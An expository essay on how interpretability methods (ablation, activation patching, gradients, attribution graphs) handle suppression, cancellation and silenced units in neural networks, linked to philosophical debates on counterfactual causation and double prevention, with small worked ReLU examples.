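# Causes inside neural networks: suppression, cancellation and the limits of counterfactual tests

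## Networks as systems of equations, and how researchers intervene on them

A neural network computes its output from its input in many small arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers used in those steps (billions of them in a large language model), and since no programmer chose them, the finished network comes without an explanation of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained model by finding which internal parts produce a given behaviour. They usually change one part, run the model again, and see whether the output changes. If it does, they count the part as a cause of the behaviour.

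Philosophers have argued over that rule for about fifty years and have found cases it handles badly. Some causes have a backup that would have produced the same effect, some act only by removing an obstacle, and sometimes two influences cancel. A network can contain all of these arrangements because its parts can suppress one another as easily as they excite one another. How much this matters for the experiments depends on how networks compute, so this section starts with the arithmetic.

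### Units, weights and the residual stream

On any given input, each neuron in an artificial network has one number, its activation. The network computes it by multiplying the activations of earlier neurons by fixed numbers, called weights, and adding the results, usually with a constant. A higher activation in an earlier neuron raises the later neuron's activation if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative, in which case the connection is called inhibitory.

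The network then passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The standard example is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(s) = max(0, s). Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 on one incoming activation and −3 on another. If the incoming activations are 4 and 1, the sum is 8 − 3 = 5 and the neuron's activation is 5. If the second rises to 3, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. Raising the second from 3 to 10 then has no effect, because the activation is already 0 and can't go lower. Many current language models use smoother functions with much the same shape as ReLU.

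A "unit" is any part of the network that a researcher treats as one variable. It may be a neuron, an attention head (described below) or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Which of these make the right variables is a separate question.

Language models of the usual kind, transformers, add a particular piece of plumbing. At each position in the text the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, which are blocks of neurons like those above) process one position at a time. Each head and each MLP layer reads the current stream, computes a list of the same length and adds it back in. The stream is therefore a running sum:

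final stream = starting vector + everything the heads wrote + everything the MLP layers wrote

A later component can remove what an earlier one wrote to the stream only by adding its opposite, so both remain active while their contributions offset each other. The model converts the final stream into one score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the stream, each logit is a sum of positive and negative contributions from the components.

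Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities. Researchers studying a choice between two words usually track the logit difference, which is the first word's logit minus the second's. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 2 means the first word is about 7.4 times as likely as the second.

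### The forward pass as a structural causal model

A forward pass, which is one run of a network from input to output, is a list of equations, so it is easy to restate in the framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal inference. As *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) summarises it, a structural causal model consists of variables, a graph without loops whose arrows mark direct causal relations, and an equation giving each variable's value from its parents in the graph and from noise. Some variables, such as the input to a network, get their values from outside the model. In a network there is usually no noise. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small feedforward network as three successive equations and points out that fixing the input and the intervention fixes every activation.

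A smaller network will serve here. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three units:

- A = ReLU(x₁)
- B = ReLU(x₂ − A)
- Y = 3A + B

One can think of the output Y as a logit difference. A feeds Y directly and also inhibits B, which feeds Y too. On the input (4, 6), A is 4, B is 6 − 4 = 2, and Y is 12 + 2 = 14.

An intervention replaces one of these equations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls the intervention hard if the replacement is a constant. In Pearl's notation, do(A = 0) means replacing the equation for A with A = 0 and solving the system again with the other equations unchanged. Values upstream of A stay the same, and the usual equations determine the downstream values. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different formula.

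In epidemiology or economics, a structural causal model is a conjecture, and researchers spend most of their effort testing it. For a neural network, the model is the program itself. Geiger and colleagues remark that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's low-level variables with perfect precision, unlike those of weather, brains or economies. They add that, in one sense, all the low-level causal facts are already known, but nobody can understand them in that form. Perfect access also does not guarantee a single answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that most current interpretability tasks try to infer structures that the evidence does not uniquely determine.

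The full graph is also less informative than it looks. *The Tangled Web They Weave* observes that interventions on single neurons reveal a link to every downstream neuron, which only reproduces the network's architecture. An arrow in the graph does not guarantee an effect on a particular input. Geiger and colleagues count one variable as a parent of another if there is *some* setting of the remaining variables at which changing the first changes the second. On the input (8, 6), the small network has A = 8 and B = 0, and lowering A to 7 leaves B at 0. A is still a parent of B, because on (4, 6) lowering A from 4 to 3 raises B from 2 to 3. The graph records which influences are possible, but an experimenter wants to know which ones had an effect on a given input.

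### Ablation, patching, and two kinds of effect

Interpretability researchers call knocking out a unit "ablation". Because the unit must still have some value, they have to choose a substitute for its activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average over a sample of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. The choice affects the result, and researchers disagree about which substitute is right.

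Activation patching picks the other input on purpose. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with subject–verb agreement. The original input is "The manager", which should continue with "is"; the second input, "The managers", differs minimally and should continue with "are". The researcher

1. runs the model on "The managers" and stores the activation of one component;
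2. runs it on "The manager" and records the logit difference between the two verbs;
3. runs "The manager" again with the stored activation in place of the component's own, and records how far the logit difference moved.

If it moves towards "are", the component carried some of the information about number, at least on this pair of inputs.

In the small network, let the original input be (4, 6) and the second input (1, 2), which gives A = 1, B = 1 and Y = 4. Suppose A averages 3 over some sample. The table shows the result of each intervention on A, first with B free to respond and then with B held at its original value of 2.

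| Value given to A | B responds | Y | Total effect | Y with B held at 2 | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (untouched) | 2 | 14 | – | 14 | – |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 6 | 6 | −8 | 2 | −12 |
| 3 (mean ablation) | 3 | 12 | −2 | 11 | −3 |
| 1 (patched from the second input) | 5 | 8 | −6 | 5 | −9 |

The total effect is the change in the output when the researcher changes a unit and everything downstream may respond. The direct effect is the change when the other units stay at their original values. The direct effect is larger in every row because lowering A also releases B, and B's rise makes up a third of the loss. The total effect measures what would happen if A went missing, and the direct effect measures how much of Y came straight from A, so neither is the "true" effect. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits in a transformer, researchers freeze all later heads and MLP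 layers, so that the change can reach the logits only through the residual stream.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "total effect" differently from the table. In the survey, it means the change in output when the whole input changes (14 to 4 in the example). The survey calls the result of patching a single component an "indirect effect", because it measures how much of the input's influence passes through that component. The indirect effect of the input through A is the same −6 that the table lists as the total effect of A (the sign depends on which run one subtracts from which).

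Patching also has a direction. Mueller's recipe carries an activation from the second run into the original. Asiaee describes the reverse, in which the researcher runs the second, "corrupted" prompt and restores one component to its value from the original, "clean" run. The score is then the share of the clean behaviour that the patch recovers:

recovery = (Y patched − Y corrupted) / (Y clean − Y corrupted)

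Restoring A = 4 on the input (1, 2) lowers B to ReLU(2 − 4) = 0 and gives Y = 12, so the recovery is (12 − 4) / (14 − 4) = 0.8. The opposite patch, shown in the table, lowers Y from 14 to 8, which is 0.6 of the same gap. The two figures differ only because ReLU stops B at 0 in the first patch but doesn't limit its change in the second.

Asiaee clips the recovery to between 0 and 1 because the confidence intervals he wants to attach need a bounded score. This is a drawback for studying suppression. If restoring a component pushes the output *below* the corrupted baseline, the ratio is negative and gets clipped to 0, the same score as for a component that does nothing.

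### Counterfactual dependence as the working notion of cause

All these experiments share an idea of what a cause is, which the philosopher David Lewis put in its standard form in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) states it, an event e causally depends on a distinct event c if and only if e would occur if c occurred, and e would not occur if c did not. When both events actually happened, the first condition is already met, so e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have happened without c.

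Lewis's definition has two conditions that also apply to networks. First, the events must be distinct, so that neither is part of the other. Writing "Larry" depends on writing "rr", but not causally, and the same is true of a layer's activations and one neuron in that layer. Second, the counterfactual must not "backtrack", which would mean reasoning from the absence of c to what must have been different earlier. Instead, we hold the past fixed up to about the moment of c and let events follow the ordinary laws from there. Lewis allowed a small miracle at that point, a local breach of the laws that removes c. A hard intervention is almost literally such a miracle, because it breaks one equation once and leaves the others intact.

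Counterfactuals are usually hard to check because no one can rerun history. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a model's counterfactual output as what the model would have produced under an intervention, with all other external factors held fixed. For a network, these factors are the input and the random seed, if there is one, so a researcher can hold them fixed and run the counterfactual.

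That convenience explains much of the notion's success. The older alternative was probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read some property, such as grammatical number, from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. An intervention tests whether it does. Mueller and colleagues credit a 2020 method by Vig and co-workers with making interventions popular. The method scored individual neurons and attention heads by their effect on the output. It could therefore measure degrees of effect, whereas Lewis's original definition concerned whether an event happens at all. In 2024 Mueller wrote that interpretability research "takes counterfactual theories of causality for granted", and that "causal method" in practice means a method that uses counterfactual interventions.

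Inferring "no cause" from "no change" can be a mistake. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes components outside a circuit, the set of components said to carry out a behaviour, as having no causal weight on the prediction, whatever their activations. If researchers identify the circuit by patching, that description is safe only to the extent that patching finds all the causes. Lewis held that dependence was sufficient for causation but not necessary, and defined a cause as anything connected to the effect by a chain of dependences. His definition also concerns one event on one occasion, while published patching scores are typically averages over many prompts.

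### Neuron diagrams

Philosophers test definitions like Lewis's on neuron diagrams, which look like pictures of neural networks but follow different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) explains the conventions. Each circle is an idealised neuron that either fires or does not fire at a set time, and a grey circle is one that fired. An arrow is a stimulating connection, so if the neuron at its base fires, the neuron at its head fires too, unless something inhibits it. A line ending in a small circle is an inhibiting connection, so if the neuron at its base fires, the neuron at its head does not fire, whatever other signals reach it. Some authors also use the diagrams to represent everyday stories about thrown rocks and broken windows. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has criticised that practice, but the diagrams are harmless when read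 simply as systems of neurons.

Neuron diagrams differ from trained networks mainly in how inhibition works. Suppose that three neurons stimulate e, a fourth inhibits it, and all four fire. In a diagram, e stays silent however many neurons stimulate it. Now make e a ReLU unit with a weight of 2 from each of the three and −3 from the fourth, and set all four activations to 1. The sum is 6 − 3 = 3, so the inhibitor has only halved e's activation. A weight of −6 would silence e, but only until one of the stimulating activations grew. Suppression in a trained network can therefore be partial or fail in ways that a diagram cannot show. Stimulation also varies by degree. One arrow is enough to make a neuron in a diagram fire fully, while a unit in a network may need several inputs at once and then respond more or less strongly.

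The diagrams are still a special case of networks. Suppose every activation is 0 or 1, each of the n arrows into a neuron has a weight of 1, each inhibiting line has a weight of −n, and s is the weighted sum of the inputs. Then ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is 1 if at least one stimulating neuron fires and no inhibitor does, and 0 otherwise, which is exactly the philosophers' rule. ReLU units with hand-picked weights can therefore reproduce any puzzle that philosophers can draw with these two kinds of line. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces anything like this.

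## How a unit can matter by switching another unit off

A unit in a trained network can reduce another unit's influence in at least three ways: by silencing it, by cancelling its contribution, or by scaling that contribution down. An inhibiting line in a neuron diagram represents only the first, since all it can do is stop a neuron from firing. Each of the three affects the recorded activations differently.

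### Silencing, cancelling and scaling down

A unit switches another off by pushing the other's weighted sum of inputs, called the preactivation, below the point where the non-linear function begins to respond. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 4 from one source and −7 from another. Its preactivation is −3 and its activation is 0. The activation would also be 0 if both sources had been off, so the activations alone don't show that the unit was suppressed. The preactivation is slightly more informative, but −3 alone doesn't show that one source contributed 4.

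Cancellation, as in the residual stream, needs no threshold. If an attention head adds 4 to a logit and a later MLP layer adds −3, both numbers are visible in a record of each component's output, but not in the total alone. Silencing also starts as a cancellation, since the −7 outweighs the 4 in an ordinary sum, but ReLU then sets the negative result to zero.

Scaling works by multiplication, and a transformer does it in several places. An attention head gives each position a score, then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. With two positions scoring 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If an earlier unit raises the second score to 2, both weights become 0.5, and the first position contributes about 43% less even though nothing about it has changed.

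Softmax can shrink a contribution but can't reverse its sign. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) describes a model that represents each word by several "sense" vectors and combines them with weights that may be negative. After training, 45% of the total weight was negative, and every sense had positive weights in some contexts and negative weights in others. An attention head that uses softmax can still lower a logit, because the vector it copies may contribute negatively to it.

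Many language models also use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron computes two sums from the same input, passes one through a non-linear function to get a gate, and multiplies the other by that gate. If the gate is 0.05 and the other sum is 8, the neuron outputs 0.4. Normalisation has a similar effect on the whole residual stream, because it divides every entry by a measure of the stream's overall size. If a stream has two entries, 3 and 4, dividing by their root mean square turns the 3 into 0.85. If another component raises the 4 to 12, the same 3 becomes 0.34.

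In all these cases, the unit that loses influence keeps its activation. The reduction is in the multiplier (the attention weight, the gate or the denominator), which a researcher can also record to see how much influence the unit lost. To find out which earlier unit caused the loss, the researcher has to trace how the model computed the multiplier.

### A network that depends on a silent unit

Silencing causes the most trouble for the usual methods, and a network with three units is enough to show why:

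- A is the input unit
- D = ReLU(1 − 2A)
- E = ReLU(1 − D)

The connections from A to D and from D to E are both inhibitory, with weights of −2 and −1 respectively. When A = 1, the preactivation of D is −1, so D is 0 and E is 1. When A = 0, D is 1 and E is 0. E is therefore on only because A keeps D off. Philosophers disagree about whether removing a preventer counts as causing, but E does depend on A.

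We can now set A = 1 and compare how much of E each method attributes to A. One common method scores a connection by multiplying the sending unit's activation by the connection's weight. This gives 1 × −2 = −2 from A to D and 0 × −1 = 0 from D to E, so the method attributes none of E to A along this path.

The gradient, which is the rate at which E changes as A changes slightly, is the product of the slopes along the path. D's ReLU has a slope of 0 at a preactivation of −1, so the gradient is 0.

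Setting A to 0 removes E entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced integrated gradients, a method that also detects that E depends on A. It moves the input from a chosen baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance moved. E rises with a slope of 2 from A = 0 to A = ½, and the slope is 0 from there to A = 1, so the score is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

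| Method, at A = 1 | Score for A |
|---|---|
| Weight × activation, along A → D → E | 0 |
| Gradient of E with respect to A | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from A = 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from A = 0.75 | 0 |
| Fall in E under zero ablation | 1 |
| Fall in E under mean ablation, if A averages 0.75 | 0 |

The two methods give A a score of zero for different reasons. Weight times activation correctly splits E's preactivation into 1 from the constant and 0 from D, but A gets no credit because its effect is to keep D's contribution at zero. The gradient is also correct about small changes, since A could fall from 1 to just above ½ without affecting E.

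Ablation and integrated gradients detect A's effect on E only if the replacement value or baseline is below ½, because D starts to respond only when A falls below that point. If A is 1 on three-quarters of a sample and 0 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 0.75, so D stays at 0 and E doesn't change. With a single input, integrated gradients always equals the difference in output between the baseline and the actual value, so here it can't do better than ablation to the same baseline.

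Zero-ablating D is even less informative, because its activation is already 0 and nothing changes. To test a silenced unit like D, a researcher has to turn it on, for example by patching in its value from the run with A = 0, which sets D to 1 and switches E off.

This network is another form of a familiar example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat afterwards. Substituting x = 2A gives exactly E for any A of 0 or more. The example shows that gradients violate sensitivity, the requirement that a feature get a non-zero score if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help. Guided backpropagation also fails, because it passes a signal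 back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is on. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid the problem by comparing the input with a baseline, but *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that they violate another requirement.

Smoother functions make the flat region less flat, but they don't remove the problem. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that gradients can be tiny all along a path through such a function, which makes integrated gradients tiny too. The gradient can also have the wrong sign. GELU, a smooth function common in language models, dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. If D uses GELU instead of ReLU, ablating A lowers E from 1.16 to 0.16, but the gradient at A = 1 is −0.17, which wrongly suggests that A lowers E.

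Researchers keep using gradients because patching every component separately takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching estimates the results of all the patches from a single backward pass, assuming that the output changes linearly. Suppose A = 0.1 in the small network's corrupted run, and a researcher wants to estimate the effect of restoring A to 1. The slope at 0.1 is 2, so the estimated rise is 1.8, but the actual rise is 0.8. If the researcher starts from A = 1 and patches in 0.1 instead, the estimated change is 0, but the output actually falls by 0.8. The approximation can therefore overstate an effect or miss it, depending on which side of the threshold it starts from.

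Scaling up counterfactual tests produces similar errors. *AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses real effects: when attention is saturated, and when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. As an example of saturation, suppose one of two positions has an attention score 6 higher than the other, which gives it a weight of 0.998. A straight-line estimate predicts that the weight will fall by about 0.015 if the scores become equal, but it actually falls by almost 0.5. *AtP* addresses this by recomputing the softmax exactly and approximating only what follows. To address cancellation, the method randomly drops some of the terms in the backward pass so that they offset each other less.

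*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead flags suspect estimates with a reliability score and corrects them using second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. This could help where a function curves, but at A = 1 in the small network every derivative is 0, so a correction computed there would also be 0.

### Why attribution graphs omit silenced units

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active parts of a model contribute to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, uses "features" as the units of these graphs rather than the model's own neurons. The features come from a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers while using few features at a time. The largest transcoder for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only on the order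 of a hundred are active at any token position.

The nodes of the graph are these active features, the input tokens, the output logits and error terms for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. The value of an edge is the source's activation times its weight on the target. The researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt, so that each feature's preactivation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

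Under the same rules, the graph of the small network at A = 1 has no node for D, because D is inactive, so it can't include the edge of −2 from A to D. E is a node, but it has no edge from A. The graph could still show cancellation, since a negative edge can join two active nodes. It can't show silencing because the silenced unit is missing, and it leaves out much of the scaling because the researchers have frozen the multipliers.

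Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge both omissions. For attention, they give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the output "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. On inactive features, they write that the method's convenience depends on the assumption "that only active features are involved in the mechanism underlying a model's responses", and that this need not be true. For instance, they found that features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A graph of active features can't explain why the "can't answer" features were off.

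Reading the transcoder's weights directly, instead of studying individual prompts, may not avoid the problem. Many of those weights have little to do with how the model behaves, so researchers need a way to discard them. An obvious filter keeps only connections between features that are active together. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this filter removes the most effective inhibitory connections, because if A reliably switches D off, the two are never active together.

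Later work has the same limitation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes images as well as text, and includes only active features. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* likewise computes direct effects from each non-zero feature.

### Finding the units that are off

The simplest remedy is to compare prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed "can't answer" features by pairing questions about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and examining any feature that was active on at least one prompt of a pair. In the small network, this amounts to comparing A = 1 with A = 0. It works well if the researcher already suspects what is causing the suppression, because the second prompt has to remove it. This requirement is a real drawback for a method that was attractive because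 it needed no hypothesis in advance.

They also suggest a search that wouldn't need a well-chosen prompt: ablate active features and look for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from switching on. This search would find D when it ablated A, but it would miss a unit with two inhibitors that are each strong enough to silence it.

A similar search has been done on models of gene activity in single cells. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports ablating 120 features in one such model and measuring the effects on features downstream. Of the 52,116 effects that passed its thresholds, 80.1% were reductions, and the paper interprets the remaining fifth or so as releases from suppression. (It calls the reductions "inhibitory", the reverse of the usage here, because it labels each effect by the direction of the change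 after ablation.) The releases show that these models contain plenty of suppression, but not which kind, since cancelling and scaling would also produce a rise after ablation.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapt attribution graphs to image generators and explain a chosen feature's preactivation rather than its activation. This small change helps with silencing because the chosen feature can be off. When A = 1, D's preactivation of −1 would break down into a constant of 1 and a contribution of −2 from A, which would show that A inhibits D. But the researcher still has to choose D. Mazur and colleagues include only active features as sources when they trace further back, so a graph that starts from E would still miss D. They also add up each feature's contributions across image and text positions to keep the graph readable, and they note that this can hide cancellations.

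A more demanding approach is to ablate units in many combinations. Suppose someone claims that E needs neither A nor D. Removing both seems to confirm the claim, because E remains at 1. But removing A alone refutes it, because D then switches on and E falls to 0. The first test missed A's role because it also removed D, the unit A suppresses. Researchers risk the same mistake whenever they test a proposed circuit by ablating everything else at once.

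Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues observed this in a small language model with 67 million parameters (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026). They split its weight matrices into many simple pieces and looked for the pieces that the model needed to continue "The princess lost" with "her". The intact model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. With just six pieces the probability was 0.895, so those six seem more than enough to explain the prediction.

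The researchers then used an optimisation procedure to search for the most damaging way to restore some of the discarded pieces, fully or partly. The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces were enough to promote "her" but, according to the researchers, did not suppress other pathways that would have produced different words.

When the researchers included this adversarial test in the search, they ended up with 150 pieces, and the worst case they found was a probability of 0.443. Some of the 144 additional pieces presumably do the suppressing, although being in the larger set doesn't prove that a piece does. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such a search can also exploit random interference from parts the model was hardly using. They haven't settled how much robustness to require.

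Another method is to average over combinations. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average amount a unit adds when it joins each possible grouping of the others. In the small network at A = 1, E is 1 with both A and D present, 1 with A alone, 0 with D alone and 1 with neither. A adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins after D, so its Shapley value is ½. D's Shapley value is −½, even though its activation on this input is 0.

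Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, applied this idea to a small recurrent network that predicts a chaotic time series. Node 32 contributed a lot to the output even though its activity barely fluctuated. They concluded that recorded activity can be a poor guide to what a unit contributes. Node 32 was nearly silent, whereas D is switched off, so the two cases differ slightly. The averaging also has a drawback when explaining a particular occasion, because D's −½ comes entirely from groupings without A, and A was present on this input.

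### Whether "off" is a fact or a convention

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call D off. For some kinds of unit, the label is arbitrary.

Some units use tanh, an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Since tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), reversing the signs of such a unit's constant and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Connections that inhibited the unit now excite it, but its outgoing connections reverse too, so the sign of any path through the unit stays the same.

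The sigmoid function σ runs from 0 to 1 and satisfies 1 − σ(s) = σ(−s), so a unit that inhibits another can be replaced by one that excites it. Let the middle unit of the small network be D = σ(10 − 20A), which is almost exactly 0 at A = 1 and almost exactly 1 at A = 0, and let E's preactivation be 1 − D. A then affects E by silencing a unit that inhibits it. If we replace D with D* = σ(20A − 10), which equals 1 − D, then E's preactivation is D*, and A affects E by exciting a unit that excites it. The two networks give the same E for every value of A.

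Some of the scores depend on which version is used. At A = 1, weight times activation from the middle unit to E is about 0 in the first version and about 1 in the second. Zero ablation of the middle unit leaves E unchanged in the first version and switches it off in the second. Both versions give the same gradient of E with respect to A, and the same result when the middle unit's value is patched in from the run with A = 0. A claim that a sigmoid unit matters is safer if it relies on scores that the relabelling doesn't change.

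ReLU units don't permit this exchange, because neither −ReLU(s) nor 1 − ReLU(s) is the output of another ReLU unit. One can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, but an output of 0 stays 0. The unit also sends nothing onward when its preactivation is below zero, whatever its outgoing weights are. Being off is therefore a fact about a ReLU unit, whereas a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends and there is no such reason to call one of them "off".

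Whether A silences the middle unit depends on how the network is wired. Since ReLU(s) = s + ReLU(−s), adding a direct connection from A to E would let us write the same function as E = ReLU(2A − D°), where D° = ReLU(2A − 1). At A = 1, the middle unit is then on instead of silenced. A contributes 2 to E directly, and D°, which is 1, cancels half of it. The original network has no direct connection from A to E, so it doesn't compute E this way, even though the outputs always agree.

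Language-model neurons that use GELU have no range of inputs over which their output is exactly zero. Transcoder features do, because researchers build them with a threshold, so describing a feature as "inactive" is primarily a statement about the replacement network. In a related point, Mueller argues that ablating a unit by setting it to zero is hard to justify unless zero is its default value, as it is for the features of sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features).

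Bushnaq and colleagues split their model into pieces that have no natural sign. Each piece reads from one direction and writes to another, and reversing both directions leaves the piece unchanged. This mattered when they edited one piece to make the model complete every emoticon with the letter "o". The piece's activation happened to be negative whenever it responded to an emoticon, so they had to point the new writing direction away from the direction for "o" to raise that letter's logit.

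## Whether removing a preventer counts as causing

In the small network of A, D and E, A keeps D off, and D would otherwise have kept E off. Philosophers call this pattern double prevention, in which one event prevents a second event that would have prevented a third. E depends on A, but A has no direct connection to E, and the only unit between them is off. Some philosophers conclude that A is not a cause of E. If they are right, an attribution graph with no edge from A to E isn't missing a cause.

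### The escort pilot

*Two Concepts of Causation*, by the philosopher Ned Hall, gives a much-discussed example. Suzy is flying a bomber to an enemy target, and Billy is flying a fighter as her only escort. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never notices the fight and bombs the target as planned. If Billy had not fired, the enemy pilot would have shot Suzy down.

The neuron diagram has six neurons:

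- a stimulates g (Suzy's flight leads to the bombing);
- b stimulates e, e stimulates f, and f inhibits g (the enemy's flight would lead to an attack that prevents the bombing);
- c inhibits e (Billy's shot stops the enemy).

Neurons a, b and c fire together. Because c inhibits e, both e and f stay silent and g fires. If c had not fired, e and f would have fired and g would have stayed silent.

With ReLU units, the diagram becomes e = ReLU(b − c), f = e and g = ReLU(a − f). If a, b and c are all 1, then e = f = 0 and g = 1. Changing c to 0 gives e = f = 1 and g = 0. The network of A, D and E has the same structure, except that D replaces both e and f, and constants replace a and b.

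Hall asked people informally whether Billy's shot caused the bombing, and their answers varied a lot. Billy seems to deserve part of the credit, but nothing physical connects his shot to Suzy's flight.

### Dependence and production

Hall thinks that both reactions are right, because they concern two different relations. One is dependence, the counterfactual relation that ablation tests. The other he calls production, which is what we have in mind when we say that one event helped to generate or bring about another. He holds that production obeys three principles:

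- *Transitivity*: if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third.
- *Locality*: a continuous series of intermediate causes in space and time connects a cause to its effect.
- *Intrinsicness*: whether a process is causal depends only on the laws of nature and on what the process itself is like, and not on its surroundings.

Counterfactual theories tend to rely on these principles to handle backups. Hall argues that each one conflicts with the claim that dependence is enough for causation.

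If Billy's shot caused the bombing, it did so across a gap in space and time, which violates locality. Laws that allow action at a distance are supposed to be unusual, but on this view even the classical laws of elastic collisions would allow it, since one collision can prevent a second that would have prevented a third. Absences might fill the gap, such as the enemy's failure to approach and his failure to shoot. Hall replies that these absences, if they have a location, are where the enemy would have been. Had he approached, Suzy might have swerved to avoid him, so that place need not be on her actual route.

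To show the conflict with intrinsicness, Hall adds that the enemy was waiting for orders by radio. If his base was going to tell him to attack the nearest target, the bombing depends on Billy's shot. If the base was going to call him home, it doesn't, even though the shot, Suzy's flight and the bombing are exactly the same. Whether the shot is a cause would therefore depend on what distant officers intended. Keeping intrinsicness would require counting their intentions among the causes of the bombing, which Hall calls ridiculous.

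The enemy's alarm clock illustrates the conflict with transitivity. If it hadn't rung, he would have overslept, and Billy would have had no one to shoot. The shot therefore depends on the alarm, and the bombing depends on the shot. If dependence is enough for causation and causation is transitive, then the alarm helped to cause the bombing, even though it only created a threat that Billy then removed.

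Hall keeps all three principles for production and gives up each of them for dependence. An absence, such as a failure to water the plants, can depend on other things and they can depend on it, but it can't produce anything. Billy's shot is therefore a cause of the bombing in the sense of dependence but not in the sense of production. The conflicts are convincing, but they don't show that the principles belong in exactly these two groups. Hall admits this and calls the grouping a working hypothesis.

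He also proposes a method, which he calls speculative, for calculating what produced an event. The method is to find, among the events at some earlier moment, the smallest set that would have been enough for the effect if nothing else had been happening. When a, b and c fire in the diagram, g would have fired if a had fired alone. The set therefore contains only a, which means that a helped to produce g and c didn't.

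This calculation wrongly makes A the producer of E in the network of A, D and E. If nothing is active, D's constant switches it on and D silences E, so the smallest sufficient set is A. Hall found a diagram with the same problem and added the condition that the producers at one moment must act through the producers at later moments. When the network computes D, no active unit is contributing to E, so A has nothing to act through and no longer counts as a producer. E's activation then comes entirely from its own constant, and no unit has produced it.

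Hall also recognises that some apparent causes fit neither concept. Suppose a second escort would have shot the enemy down if Billy had missed. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still doesn't produce it, but many people would give Billy some credit. Taylor (2005), in *Unified and Dis-unified Analyses of Causation*, treats such cases as a serious objection to using two concepts. Hall tentatively suggests asking what would have happened if Billy hadn't fired and the second escort had still done nothing. This resembles measuring a direct effect in a network.

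### Triggers, quasi-causes and leaning pillars

Jonathan Schaffer argues that double prevention is causation, and one of his examples is a gun. In a cocked gun, a part called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, and the spring then drives the striker into the cartridge.

Many bodily processes work the same way. Calcium makes a muscle fibre contract by stopping the protein tropomyosin from preventing the contraction. A bullet through the heart kills by stopping the blood flow that prevents the brain from dying from lack of oxygen. If double prevention is never causation, pulling a trigger doesn't cause a shot and a shot through the heart doesn't cause a death. Schaffer thinks it more reasonable to give up the requirement that a cause be physically connected to its effect.

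Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, keeps the requirement and accepts the consequences. In his theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum. Two objects interact causally when their paths cross and they exchange such a quantity. A thrown rock can therefore cause a window to break, but *not* throwing one can't cause the window to stay whole. Even holding someone's head under water doesn't strictly cause her death, because it works by keeping oxygen from her.

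Dowe calls these cases "quasi-causation". On his counterfactual definition, A prevents B if A interacts with a process that would have caused B if A had not occurred. Billy's bullets interact with the enemy's plane, but the causal process that links them to the bombing never took place.

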